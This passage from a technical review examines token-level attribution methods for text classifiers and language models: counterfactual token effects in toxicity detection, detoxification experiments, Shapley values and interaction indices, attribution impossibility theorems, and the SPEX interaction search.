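A masked model can also return the original token. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it does so in a given sentence, and let $m$ be the mean score over all other replacements. The effect in that sentence is then

$$f(s)-\mathbb{E}_{t'}[f(s')]=(1-\pi)\,\big(f(s)-m\big).$$

So the more predictable a token is, the smaller its measured effect, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Given "son of a ▢", a masked model will assign a high probability to an insult, so the insult's measured effect will be small. In the average over sentences, the factor $1-\pi$ gives the most weight to sentences in which the token is least predictable. The procedure thus removes the correlation between the token and the toxicity of its context, but it makes the result depend on how well the context predicts the token.

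*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) described this flaw two years before CFL. The paper covers input marginalization, which fills the gap in the same way as CFL but explains one text at a time and measures the effect in log-odds. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the formula above shrinks the word's effect to about 2 percent of its size. Across three datasets, BERT's top guess was the missing word about 49, 60 and 65 percent of the time. The scores of highly predictable words stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer, which shows that the scores came from the masked model and not the classifier. Excluding the original word from the candidates is not an easy fix, because the other candidates for a predictable word are all implausible.

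They also found no evidence that filling the gap works better than deleting the word. In one test they removed the 10 percent of words with the highest scores from each text and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.6 percent to 74.6 percent when the scores came from deletion and to 76.2 percent when they came from filling, so the words ranked highest by deletion were slightly more important. Deletion's top-ranked words also overlapped more with those that human annotators had marked as important. Filling did help in the retraining tests for a method that removes about half of the words at once, where deletion leaves badly broken text. These tests concern how words rank within a text rather than averages over many texts, but the shrinkage applies to both.

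Madhavan and colleagues checked how much the choice of masked model matters by replacing RoBERTa with BERT. Only 2 percent of tokens had scores that changed by more than 0.2, which they take as a sign of robustness. The check is weaker than it looks because a change of 0.2 is large compared with the scores of the group words, which are all 0.11 or lower. Most words in a vocabulary have little to do with toxicity and would score near zero with any masked model, so the 2 percent could include many of the words that matter. The two masked models are also closely related and may find the same words predictable.

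### From token scores to sentence scores

CFL stores the averages in a table with one score per token and uses them to score whole sentences. If $a_i$ is the stored score of the $i$-th token, the sentence score is either the sum or the maximum of the token scores. Madhavan and colleagues present both as cases of the $L_p$ norm,

$$A(s)=\Big(\sum_i |a_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $p=1$ for the sum and $p=\infty$ for the maximum. This is correct only if no score is negative. For two tokens with scores of −0.09 and 0.05, the sum is −0.04 and the $L_1$ norm is 0.14.

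The reason for using a table is speed. Computing it took 0.75 hours on one graphics processor, and afterwards scoring a sentence requires only looking up its words. The cost is that each token has the same score in every context. Negation shows what gets lost, here with invented classifier scores:

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Effect of adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| You are stupid | 0.90 | |
| You are not stupid | 0.20 | −0.70 |
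| You are smart | 0.05 | |
| You are not smart | 0.60 | +0.55 |

With the sum, adding "not" changes every sentence score by the stored score of "not". That score would have to be −0.70 to match the first pair and +0.55 to match the second. With the maximum, adding a word never lowers the score, so "You are not stupid" scores at least as high as "You are stupid". The same holds for every other $L_p$ norm, because each token adds a term that is zero or positive. So no choice of token scores can reproduce this table, just as no fixed word weight could reproduce the scores for "not bad".

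Madhavan and colleagues write that the structure of the language moderates each token's influence through its ATE score. A stored score is the same in every sentence where the token appears, so it can reflect that influence only on average.

How much this matters depends on how the method is used. A developer may accept a model that avoids the word "stupid" even in "nobody here is stupid". But Madhavan and Wadhawan propose extending the method to other attributes, including the sentiment of film reviews, where it would treat "not terrible" as nearly the same as "terrible".

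### The bound of 0.25

Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that a spurious word, one that occurs with toxicity without causing it, has an average effect of at most 0.25. The proof concerns a simple classifier built from word counts. Let $\hat a(w)$ be the share of sentences containing the word $w$ that carry a toxic label. The classifier gives a sentence the highest such value among its words:

$$\hat A(s)=\max_{w\in s}\hat a(w).$$

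They assume that the replacement $w'$ is less toxic than the context $c$, meaning that $\hat a(w')<\hat A(c)$. They also assume that whenever a sentence containing the spurious word is labeled toxic, some other word in it has a higher value than the spurious word.

Write $p$ for $\hat a(w)$, so that a share $p$ of the sentences with $w$ are toxic. In those sentences another word sets the maximum, so replacing $w$ changes nothing and the effect is 0. In the remaining share $1-p$, the effect can't be more than $p$, because $w$ can't raise the maximum above its own value. Together this gives

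$$\mathrm{ATE}(w)\;\le\;p\cdot 0+(1-p)\cdot p\;=\;p(1-p)\;\le\;\tfrac14,$$

with the largest value at $p=\tfrac12$.

The algebra is correct, but the bound follows almost entirely from the assumption about worse words. Under that assumption, every toxic sentence contains a worse word, so the maximum rule already makes the spurious word's effect zero in all of those sentences. The bound doesn't need the assumption about replacements, because a more toxic replacement would raise the altered sentence's score and so make the average effect smaller.

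The proof also doesn't distinguish spurious words from toxic ones. Suppose "idiot" has a value of 0.90 and always occurs beside a slur with a value of 0.95. Under the maximum rule, the classifier's score is 0.95 with or without "idiot", so its average effect is zero even though it is plainly an insult. This is an extreme case of redundancy. An average effect below 0.25 is therefore not evidence that a word is harmless.

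The assumption about worse words can also fail for the group words the theorem is meant to protect. "Immigrants don't belong here" is hostile but contains no insulting words. Suppose "immigrants" has a value of 0.60 and always occurs in sentences whose other words, and any replacement, have values of at most 0.30. Its average effect is then at least 0.30, which is above the bound.

The theorem leads to a second claim, that a sentence made up only of spurious words also scores at most 0.25. This is true when the sentence score is the maximum of the token scores. With the sum, which CFL also uses, five spurious words scoring 0.20 each would give a sentence score of 1.00.

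### Group words in seven classifiers

In the 2024 version of the theorem paper, Madhavan and Wadhawan used other classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, gradient boosting, naive Bayes and three small neural networks. They trained each one on tweets labeled for offensive language and again on news article comments labeled for hate speech. They then computed average effects for "African", "Black", "female", "gay" and "Hispanic", using RoBERTa to fill the gaps.

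The classifiers received only word counts, so they had no information about word order. Madhavan and Wadhawan also removed very common words, and standard lists of such words include "not". The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the method handles negation.

All 70 average effects are below 0.25, and the highest is 0.217. This fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because none of the seven classifiers follows the maximum rule. The tables also contain no insults, so they don't show whether the method would score insults higher than the group words.

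Madhavan and Wadhawan mainly compare each average effect with the classifier's own prediction for the group word. These are some of the results for tweets:

| Classifier | "African": prediction | "African": average effect | "female": prediction | "female": average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.174 | 0.020 | 0.297 | 0.075 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.349 | 0.009 | 0.343 | 0.183 |
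| Gradient boosting | 0.269 | 0.020 | 0.269 | 0.008 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.075 |

They interpret the gap between the two numbers as bias that the method has removed. But one number is a prediction, and the other is an effect, meaning the difference the word makes to the prediction. The prediction also includes whatever the classifier would predict without the word. Gradient boosting gives exactly 0.269 for all five group words in the tweets, probably because that is its default output when a text contains none of the words it relies on. If so, the gap of about 0.25 is mostly this default and not a bias against any group.

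The average effect is larger than the prediction in 15 of 30 cases for the neural networks, but always smaller for the four other classifiers. For "African" in the table, for example, the neural network's average effect is 0.200 and its prediction is 0.000. Madhavan and Wadhawan suggest in their discussion that the method overcorrected or that the networks underfit the data. In an appendix note, they suggest instead that the networks may have overfit, because their predictions are close to 0 or 1.

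Overcorrection is an unlikely explanation, because computing an average effect doesn't change the classifier. A word can score 0 on its own and still raise the score when it appears with other words. If a network's outputs are all close to 0 or 1, an average effect of 0.200 means that replacing "African" changes the verdict from toxic to harmless more often than the reverse, by a net of about one sentence in five. That would be a serious bias, and the prediction for the word alone does not show it.

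### Effects on generated text

Madhavan and colleagues tested whether CFL makes language models less toxic in practice. They applied it to small versions of GPT-2 and OPT, two models that continue a text. They had each model complete prompts from toxic datasets, scored the completions with the table of token effects and trained the model to lower the scores. In between, they trained it on non-toxic text to keep its language fluent.

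For the evaluation they used 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings for this purpose, and generated 25 completions per prompt. Perspective API scored the results. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. A completion counts as toxic if its score is above 0.5. The values below are before and after training, with the maximum rule for OPT and the sum for GPT-2:

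| Measure | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, expected maximum toxicity | 0.336 → 0.268 | 0.755 → 0.729 |
| OPT, share of prompts with a toxic completion | 0.237 → 0.120 | 0.966 → 0.966 |
| OPT, the same share without the prompt's own text | 0.327 → 0.199 | 0.770 → 0.717 |
| GPT-2, expected maximum toxicity | 0.313 → 0.259 | 0.770 → 0.732 |

The improvement is considerable on non-toxic prompts, where the share of prompts for which OPT wrote at least one toxic completion fell by about half. Results on toxic prompts changed little, partly because most of the measures include the prompt, which the model can't change. But even with the prompt excluded, OPT produced a toxic continuation for 72 percent of the toxic prompts. Using the sum or the maximum made little difference for either model.

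The paper also claims state-of-the-art results, but its comparison with other methods doesn't support this. As Madhavan and colleagues note, the figures for the other methods come from different subsets of the prompts. In their table, untreated GPT-2 has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.313 on non-toxic prompts, which is lower than the figure for any of the five other detoxification methods. It is much more plausible that those methods were tested on harder prompts than that all five made the model worse.

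The experiment also doesn't show how much the causal averages contribute. Penalizing a model for using words like "stupid" would probably reduce toxicity with almost any reasonable word list. A fair test would compare the model with a second one trained using, for each word, the plain share of sentences containing it that are toxic. The closest evidence relates to the original aim of not silencing talk about minorities. Detoxification with CFL impaired the model's predictions less than comparable earlier methods did on sentences about gender, race and religion from BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias.

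Madhavan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only English, that automatic toxicity scores may not match human judgments, and that the method may fail on words missing from the table.

### Token effects without the average

Later research on detoxification has moved towards effects that depend on context. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as methods that work on a model's output, and instead intervenes inside the network by changing the activity of selected attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. One version of the method uses similar examples to compute a separate adjustment for each input, because a single direction for all toxic language may be too coarse. *CausalDetox* reduced toxicity by up to 5.34 percent more than the methods it was compared with.

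Other researchers still use the effects of single tokens as a training signal, but don't average them over sentences. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a reward model that scores the steps of a language model's reasoning. The method measures how much the reward would change if an uninformative null token replaced a given token, and uses the normalized changes to divide the reward among the tokens. Because it computes these changes separately for each text, the same word can receive a large share of the reward in one answer and almost none in another.

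## Can the joint effect of several tokens be divided among them?

An analyst can always divide the joint effect of several tokens among them, but when the tokens interact, the shares depend on the rule used to divide it. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. In explanations of language models, the tokens are the players and the change in the output is the winnings.

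Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the value as the result of a random process. Start from a text in which every token is masked, and add the tokens one at a time in a random order. Each token gets credit for the change in the output when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

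$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which the tokens in $S$, and no others, come before $i$.

The two tokens in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "bad" is added first, it lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.10, and "not" then raises it to 0.70. If "not" is added first, it lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40, and "bad" then raises it to 0.70. The Shapley value of "bad" is therefore $\tfrac12(-0.4+0.3)=-0.05$ and that of "not" is $\tfrac12(0.6-0.1)=0.25$. They sum to 0.20, the total change from 0.50 to 0.70.

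Shapley values always sum to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on the fully masked text, a property called efficiency. They also satisfy symmetry (tokens that have the same effect in every context get equal shares), the dummy axiom (a token that never changes the output gets nothing) and linearity (if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each token's share is the sum of its shares for those two models). Dhamdhere and colleagues note that no other way of scoring single tokens satisfies all four axioms.

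### Three answers for "not bad"

Two simpler methods give quite different numbers for the same sentence:

| Method | "bad" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each word alone to the masked text | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Remove each word from the full text (leave-one-out) | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| Shapley value | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.20 |

These numbers differ because they measure different things. None of them contains any estimation error, so running the classifier more often wouldn't bring them closer together. The leave-one-out effect measures how the classifier's output would change if an editor cut "bad" from this sentence. The top row shows the effect of each word with nothing around it. The Shapley value is the share of the 0.20 credited to each word. Adding or removing "bad" doesn't change the output by 0.05 in any version of the sentence.

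The Shapley value is also an average token effect, taken over a particular distribution of contexts. For two tokens, it equals Yates's equally weighted main effect. For more tokens, the contexts are no longer weighted equally, because each possible number of other tokens present gets the same total weight. In a text of 20 tokens, the context with all 19 other tokens masked and the context with all 19 present each get a weight of 1/20. If the analyst instead flipped a fair coin to decide whether to mask each token, each of these contexts would have a weight of 1/524,288. The Shapley value is as well defined as any other average effect, but its distribution of contexts comes from a rule for sharing credit rather than from how people write.

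Researchers often use Shapley values to attribute language model outputs to inputs because leave-one-out effects understate the contribution of redundant inputs. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) trains a model to find varied solutions to a problem and has to divide credit among solutions that follow the same reasoning. In its formula, $m$ identical solutions have a total value of $\log(1+mc)$, where $c$ is a constant. With $c=1$, four copies have a total value of 1.61. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.40 but a leave-one-out effect of only 0.22, so the leave-one-out effects add up to little more than half of the total.

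Leave-one-out can give contributors too little credit even when they are not exact duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which three cooperating AI agents receive 3, 11 and 0 points under the reference method, but 0, 8 and 0 under leave-one-out. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which is about choosing what to cut from a model's context, also shows that leave-one-out can fail when there is redundancy.

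### What the division hides

The Shapley value gives redundant tokens a reasonable share, but it doesn't show that they are redundant. Take the prompt in which either "Lisbon" or "Portugal" is enough to suggest the answer "Portuguese", and compare it with two other prompts. In one of these, two clues work only together, and in the other, each clue adds the same amount regardless of the other:

| Prompt | Neither token | One token | Both tokens | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each |
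|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.425 |
| Both tokens are necessary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| The tokens don't interact | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The two prompts have identical Shapley values, although deleting one token would barely matter in the first and would ruin the answer in the second. Shapley values stay the same whenever both one-token scores rise or fall by the same amount. For example, a classifier that scores 0.50 with neither word, 0.45 with "bad" alone, 0.75 with "not" alone and 0.70 with both would give the same Shapley values as in the "not bad" example, −0.05 for "bad" and +0.25 for "not", but in that classifier "bad" lowers the score with or without "not".

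*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a version of this for two models that always give the same response. Each model gets a Shapley value of one half, and the paper concludes that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy.

Like any other average effect, a Shapley value can also be zero because opposite effects cancel.

With two tokens, the interaction can be recovered by doubling the difference between a token's leave-one-out effect and its Shapley value. For "bad", this gives $2(0.30+0.05)=0.70$. With more tokens, the difference combines interactions among different numbers of tokens. A text of 20 tokens has over a million outcomes, one for each subset of tokens, but only 20 Shapley values, so much of the information is necessarily lost.

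### Giving interactions their own scores

The alternative is to stop dividing the interactions and to report them. The economist John Harsanyi described such an expansion in 1963, and mathematicians know its coefficients as the Möbius transform. It uses the interaction $I(S)$ from the factorial experiments above, with everything outside $S$ masked, and writes the output for any set $T$ of present tokens as

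$$f(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}I(S).$$

For "not bad" this is $0.70=0.50-0.40-0.10+0.70$, where the terms on the right are for the masked text, "bad", "not" and the pair, in that order. Dividing each interaction equally among its tokens gives the Shapley values. "Bad" then gets $-0.40+0.35=-0.05$, and the large effect of the pair is no longer visible.

The expansion reproduces every outcome exactly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* states this as a theorem and uses it to treat the interactions as the patterns by which a language model reaches its answer. The theorem gives limited support for that interpretation, because it holds for any function of present and absent tokens, including a table of random numbers. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's tests on multiple-choice questions, where a few percent of the interactions were enough to reproduce the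 models' outputs closely.

The same experiments showed that a small change to the prompt can greatly change individual interactions. In one example, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. They counted an interaction as unstable if its sign reversed or its size more than doubled or halved. In their case studies, 60 to 80 percent of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

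Arithmetic may explain part of this. Calculating the interaction among four words means adding and subtracting 16 outputs, so small shifts in the outputs can add up to a large shift in the interaction. This would also fit the finding that interactions among many words were the least stable.

The choice of expansion matters too. Harsanyi's terms are AND interactions, which count only when all their tokens are present. Researchers also use OR interactions, which count when at least one is present. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) defines them as

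$$I^{\mathrm{or}}(S)=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}f(N\setminus L),$$

after setting the output for the fully masked text to zero. In the Lisbon prompt, the AND interactions are 0.83 for each word and −0.81 for the pair. The OR interactions are 0.02 for each word and +0.81 for the pair. Both reproduce the same four probabilities, but the OR version is a more natural description of two words that can replace each other. The prompt-sensitivity paper uses a mixture of AND and OR terms, which helps to keep the number of large terms small.

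### Why interaction indices disagree

A full expansion has as many terms as there are outcomes, so most analysts want scores only for single tokens and pairs, and then need a rule for the larger interactions. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) lists versions of efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom that the full Harsanyi expansion satisfies. But Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) emphasize in *Faith-Shap* that these four axioms no longer determine a single set of scores once sets of tokens can have scores. Each interaction index (a rule that scores sets as well as single tokens) adds a further requirement.

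Let $\Delta_{ij}f(T)$ be the interaction of tokens $i$ and $j$ when the tokens in $T$ are also present and the rest are masked. The Banzhaf interaction index is its plain average over all contexts:

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\Delta_{ij}f(T).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages the same quantity but gives each context size equal total weight. In both indices, a single token's score is an average that already includes its share of the interactions, so the scores of tokens and pairs generally don't add up to the total effect.

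The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues restores efficiency. For explanations up to pairs, a single token's score is its effect when added alone to the masked text. The score of a pair is

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\Delta_{ij}f(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}.$$

This is the average interaction between $i$ and $j$, given the tokens that come before both in a random order. The extra requirement is that single-token scores exclude larger interactions, so the pair scores must include all interactions among three or more tokens.

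Faith-Shap starts from a different property. Tsai and colleagues point out that Shapley values are the best additive approximation to the table of outcomes under a certain weighting, which requires an exact match for the fully masked and the full text. For "not bad" the approximation is poor. It predicts $0.50-0.05=0.45$ for "bad" alone, whereas the classifier gives 0.10. Faith-Shap adds pair terms to this approximation and chooses all the scores $e_T$ to minimize

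$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Big(f(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le 2}e_T\Big)^2,$$

with $\mu(S)$ proportional to $(n-1)/\big(\binom{n}{|S|}|S|(n-|S|)\big)$ and infinite for the masked and full texts. A variant, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all versions of the text equally.

In a two-token text there are no larger interactions to distribute, and every index gives the pair "not bad" a score of 0.70. Disagreement begins with "only". With that word added, the full sentence scores 0.10 and the total effect is −0.40. The scores are:

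| Token or set | Harsanyi | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | −0.400 | −0.225 | −0.400 | −0.283 |
| "not" | −0.100 | +0.125 | −0.100 | +0.017 |
| "only" | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.117 |
| "not", "bad" | +0.700 | +0.350 | +0.467 | +0.350 |
| "only", "bad" | 0 | −0.350 | −0.233 | −0.350 |
| "not", "only" | +0.100 | −0.250 | −0.133 | −0.250 |
| All three | −0.700 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
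| Sum | −0.400 | −0.475 | −0.400 | −0.400 |

The single-token score of "only" is zero, negative or positive depending on the index, even though the classifier is the same. Its Shapley value, −0.183, differs from all of these scores. The values differ because each index distributes the three-way interaction of −0.70 differently.

The indices also reproduce different parts of the table of outcomes. Shapley-Taylor scores match the masked text, the three one-word texts and the full text exactly, but miss the three two-word texts by 0.233 each. Faith-Shap matches only the masked and full texts, and misses the other six by 0.117 each. Faith-Banzhaf misses all eight by 0.0875 each. The best index depends on which versions of the text the analyst cares about.

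The papers support their indices with examples that favor them. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model with three features that each add 1, plus a bonus $c$ when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$, so the pair scores sum to the bonus. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, for a sum of $1.5c$. Faith-Shap also gives each pair $c/2$, but it lowers each feature's score to $1-c/6$, which keeps the total at $3+c$.

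Tsai and colleagues instead imagine 11 workers on a task that needs at least two people. Once two or more are working, each worker adds 1 unit of output, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the loss of 0.1, but Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1. Shapley-Taylor scores each individual worker as zero because a worker alone produces nothing, so it divides the entire output among the pairs.

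Both indices detect the interactions one would expect in film reviews, at least in selected examples from older models. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's classification of "I have Never forgot this movie". "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores individually, but the pair scored +0.818. In another review, "only" and "good" both had positive scores, but the pair scored −0.375.

### Interactions relative to ordinary text

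The indices above compare each token with a mask. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose attributing outputs to interactions relative to a distribution of ordinary inputs. They warn that researchers who score only single inputs are assuming that interactions are zero.

For two tokens, their method splits the output into an average over ordinary texts, a part for each token and a part for the interaction. A token's part is the amount by which the average output changes when that token is fixed at its actual value and the other varies independently. The interaction is whatever remains. Suppose "not" and "bad" each occur in half of all texts, independently of each other. The score of "not bad" then splits into

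$$0.70=0.425-0.025+0.125+0.175,$$

with the average first, then "bad", "not" and the interaction.

Now suppose the two words always occur together or not at all. The average score of ordinary texts rises to 0.60, the parts for the two words stay the same, and the interaction falls to zero. The classifier hasn't changed, but it is no longer unusual for "not" and "bad" to appear together. This suits one of MacLeod and colleagues' purposes, which is to detect when a model receives a combination of inputs unlike those on which people have checked it, but it would be a poor test of whether a classifier handles negation.

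They also suggest a check that takes less computation, which compares the change in output from replacing a whole set of inputs at once with the sum of the changes from replacing each one separately. If the two differ, the inputs interact, but a match doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel out.

### What attributions reveal about a model's behavior

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using attribution scores to infer how a feature affects a model's output can be no better than guessing. People often make such inferences, taking a positive score to mean that more of the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria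 had no effect on patients' survival.

Their theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is a chosen distribution of reference inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

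Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. Any test the analyst devises has a specificity (the worst-case probability of recognizing a rising model) and a sensitivity (the same for a falling model). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin without looking at the model does equally well. The result requires that the class of models include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and that the baseline include some inputs outside the neighborhood in question.

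The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave oppositely near the input. The first is a function that rises near the input. By completeness, its attribution depends on its average over the baseline, and part of the baseline lies farther from the input. Changing the function there can give the attribution any desired value without changing the function near the input. The second model is a function that falls near the input, adjusted in the same way to have the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution must answer "falling" with the same probability $t$ for both models. It is right about the rising model with probability $1-t$ and about the falling one with probability $t$, so the two probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

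The theorems concern features with continuous values, and Bilodeau and colleagues say the theorems extend to discrete features with more than a few values. They don't apply directly to a token that is either present or masked, because it has only two values. But a similar argument works for two tokens. If the outcome scale has no limits, as with log-odds, a token can have any Shapley value $\phi$ together with any leave-one-out effect $\ell$, as long as its effect when added alone is $2\phi-\ell$. A Shapley value therefore doesn't determine even the sign of the leave-one-out effect, and for "bad" the two signs are opposite.

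Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained models are better behaved than the theorem's worst case, using neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. Completeness and linearity therefore can't be the only source of difficulty. None of the datasets contained text.

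Their advice is to state the question and then answer it by running the model on the relevant inputs. For detecting whether a feature matters, they prove that $n$ random evaluations achieve perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the neighborhood, $\varepsilon$ the smallest change worth detecting and $L$ a limit on how steep the model can be. With $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, five evaluations detect such a change in one feature with a probability of 92 percent. For ten features that can vary jointly, they need roughly 20,000.

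Direct evaluation takes especially little computation when the question concerns one word in one text. To find out whether deleting "bad" would change the score, the analyst deletes it and runs the classifier once more. Computing exact Shapley values for a text of 20 tokens would require over a million runs, and the values still wouldn't show whether that deletion changes the score.

### The case for Shapley values

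Defenders of Shapley values usually want to divide a total rather than make a prediction. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to value the documents that a language model summarizes. It stresses that they are the only rule that satisfies the four axioms and that they distribute the summary's entire value. These are advantages for a company that wants to share revenue with authors. Leave-one-out effects add up to 0.04 in the Lisbon example and 1.70 when both clues are necessary, although the total to be divided is 0.85 in both cases.

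The same paper sees the low value given to each of several documents with the same content as an advantage, because it rewards authors for writing something new. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness* objects to the same arithmetic because it still gives credit to a fully redundant model. They disagree because the credit serves different purposes. Giving half the credit to each of two interchangeable sources is a sensible way to pay for them, but it wrongly suggests that removing just one would make a difference.

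Shapley values are also useful for finding candidates for closer study. *TracLLM* (2025), which searches long contexts for the texts responsible for an output, proves that these texts have positive Shapley values both when any one of them is enough to produce the output and when all of them are necessary. Leave-one-out would miss them in the first case, and adding each text alone would miss them in the second. The proof assumes that adding a text never makes the output less likely, so it doesn't extend to words like "not". *TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to individual tokens in the context.

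The four axioms give a unique division only once the analyst has fixed the table of outcomes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. The division also depends on the output scale. In log-odds, the Shapley values for "not bad" are −0.47 for "bad" and +1.32 for "not". The value for "bad" is therefore about a third the size of the value for "not", compared with a fifth on the probability scale, and the axioms don't favor either scale.

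## How large are interactions in real prompts, and can they be found?

Interactions account for much of how language models respond to real text, at least when an analyst masks random parts of it. Results in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) imply that interactions produce 16 to 41 percent of the variation in a classifier's output for film reviews, and 47 to 71 percent in a small language model's output for questions about a passage. Search methods find some of these interactions, but they need thousands of model runs for a single long prompt.

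Testing every interaction is impossible in a long prompt. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and roughly $10^{301}$ subsets. Measuring every pair only with all the other words present would take 500,501 runs, and would miss interactions among three or more words. Software that computes the usual interaction indices by enumerating subsets can handle only about 20 units.

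### A short formula for a long prompt

SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each of them involves only a few tokens. It writes the output as a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient $F(T)$ for each set $T$ of tokens:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S).$$

For "not bad", the coefficients are 0.425 for the empty set, 0.025 for "bad", −0.125 for "not" and 0.175 for the pair. Multiplying a single word's coefficient by −2 gives its equally weighted main effect, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction, 0.70.

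The coefficients contain the same information as Harsanyi's AND interactions but are easier to estimate. Each is an average over all versions of the text, so small errors in the outputs stay small. Kang and colleagues warn that the AND expansion can amplify such errors.

The coefficients also measure how large interactions are. If every token has an even chance of being masked, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's. For "not bad", the variance is 0.047, and the pair contributes 65 percent of it.

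### How SPEX searches

For a text of 1,000 words, SPEX starts with eight random masking patterns and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masked versions of the text. It computes 256 sums from the model's outputs on these versions, and each of the $2^{1000}$ unknown coefficients falls into exactly one sum. If only 100 coefficients are large, about two thirds of them will be the only large one in their sum.

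The algorithm then finds which set of words such a coefficient belongs to by running the 256 versions again with certain words flipped, from present to masked or the reverse. If it flips only "never", the coefficient of every set that contains "never" changes sign. If it flips both "never" and "fails", the coefficient of that pair keeps its sign. The signs over many such flips identify the set.

Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 rounds. SPEX takes only 55, because it flips many words at once in patterns from a BCH code, an error-correcting code for digital messages. A standard decoding algorithm then recovers the set of words from the signs. In its basic form, the decoder always succeeds if the wrong signs and the words in the set total at most five.

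SPEX does all of this with three independent groups of 256 versions. Whenever it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it. A sum that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which the decoder can read. SPEX repeats this process until it finds no more coefficients. Counting the unflipped round, the total is $3\times256\times56=43{,}008$ model runs, which can all be done in parallel because no run depends on another.

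The result is a short formula that predicts the output for any masked version of the text. An analyst can calculate Shapley values or any of the interaction indices from the formula's coefficients without running the model again.

### How much of the output interactions explain

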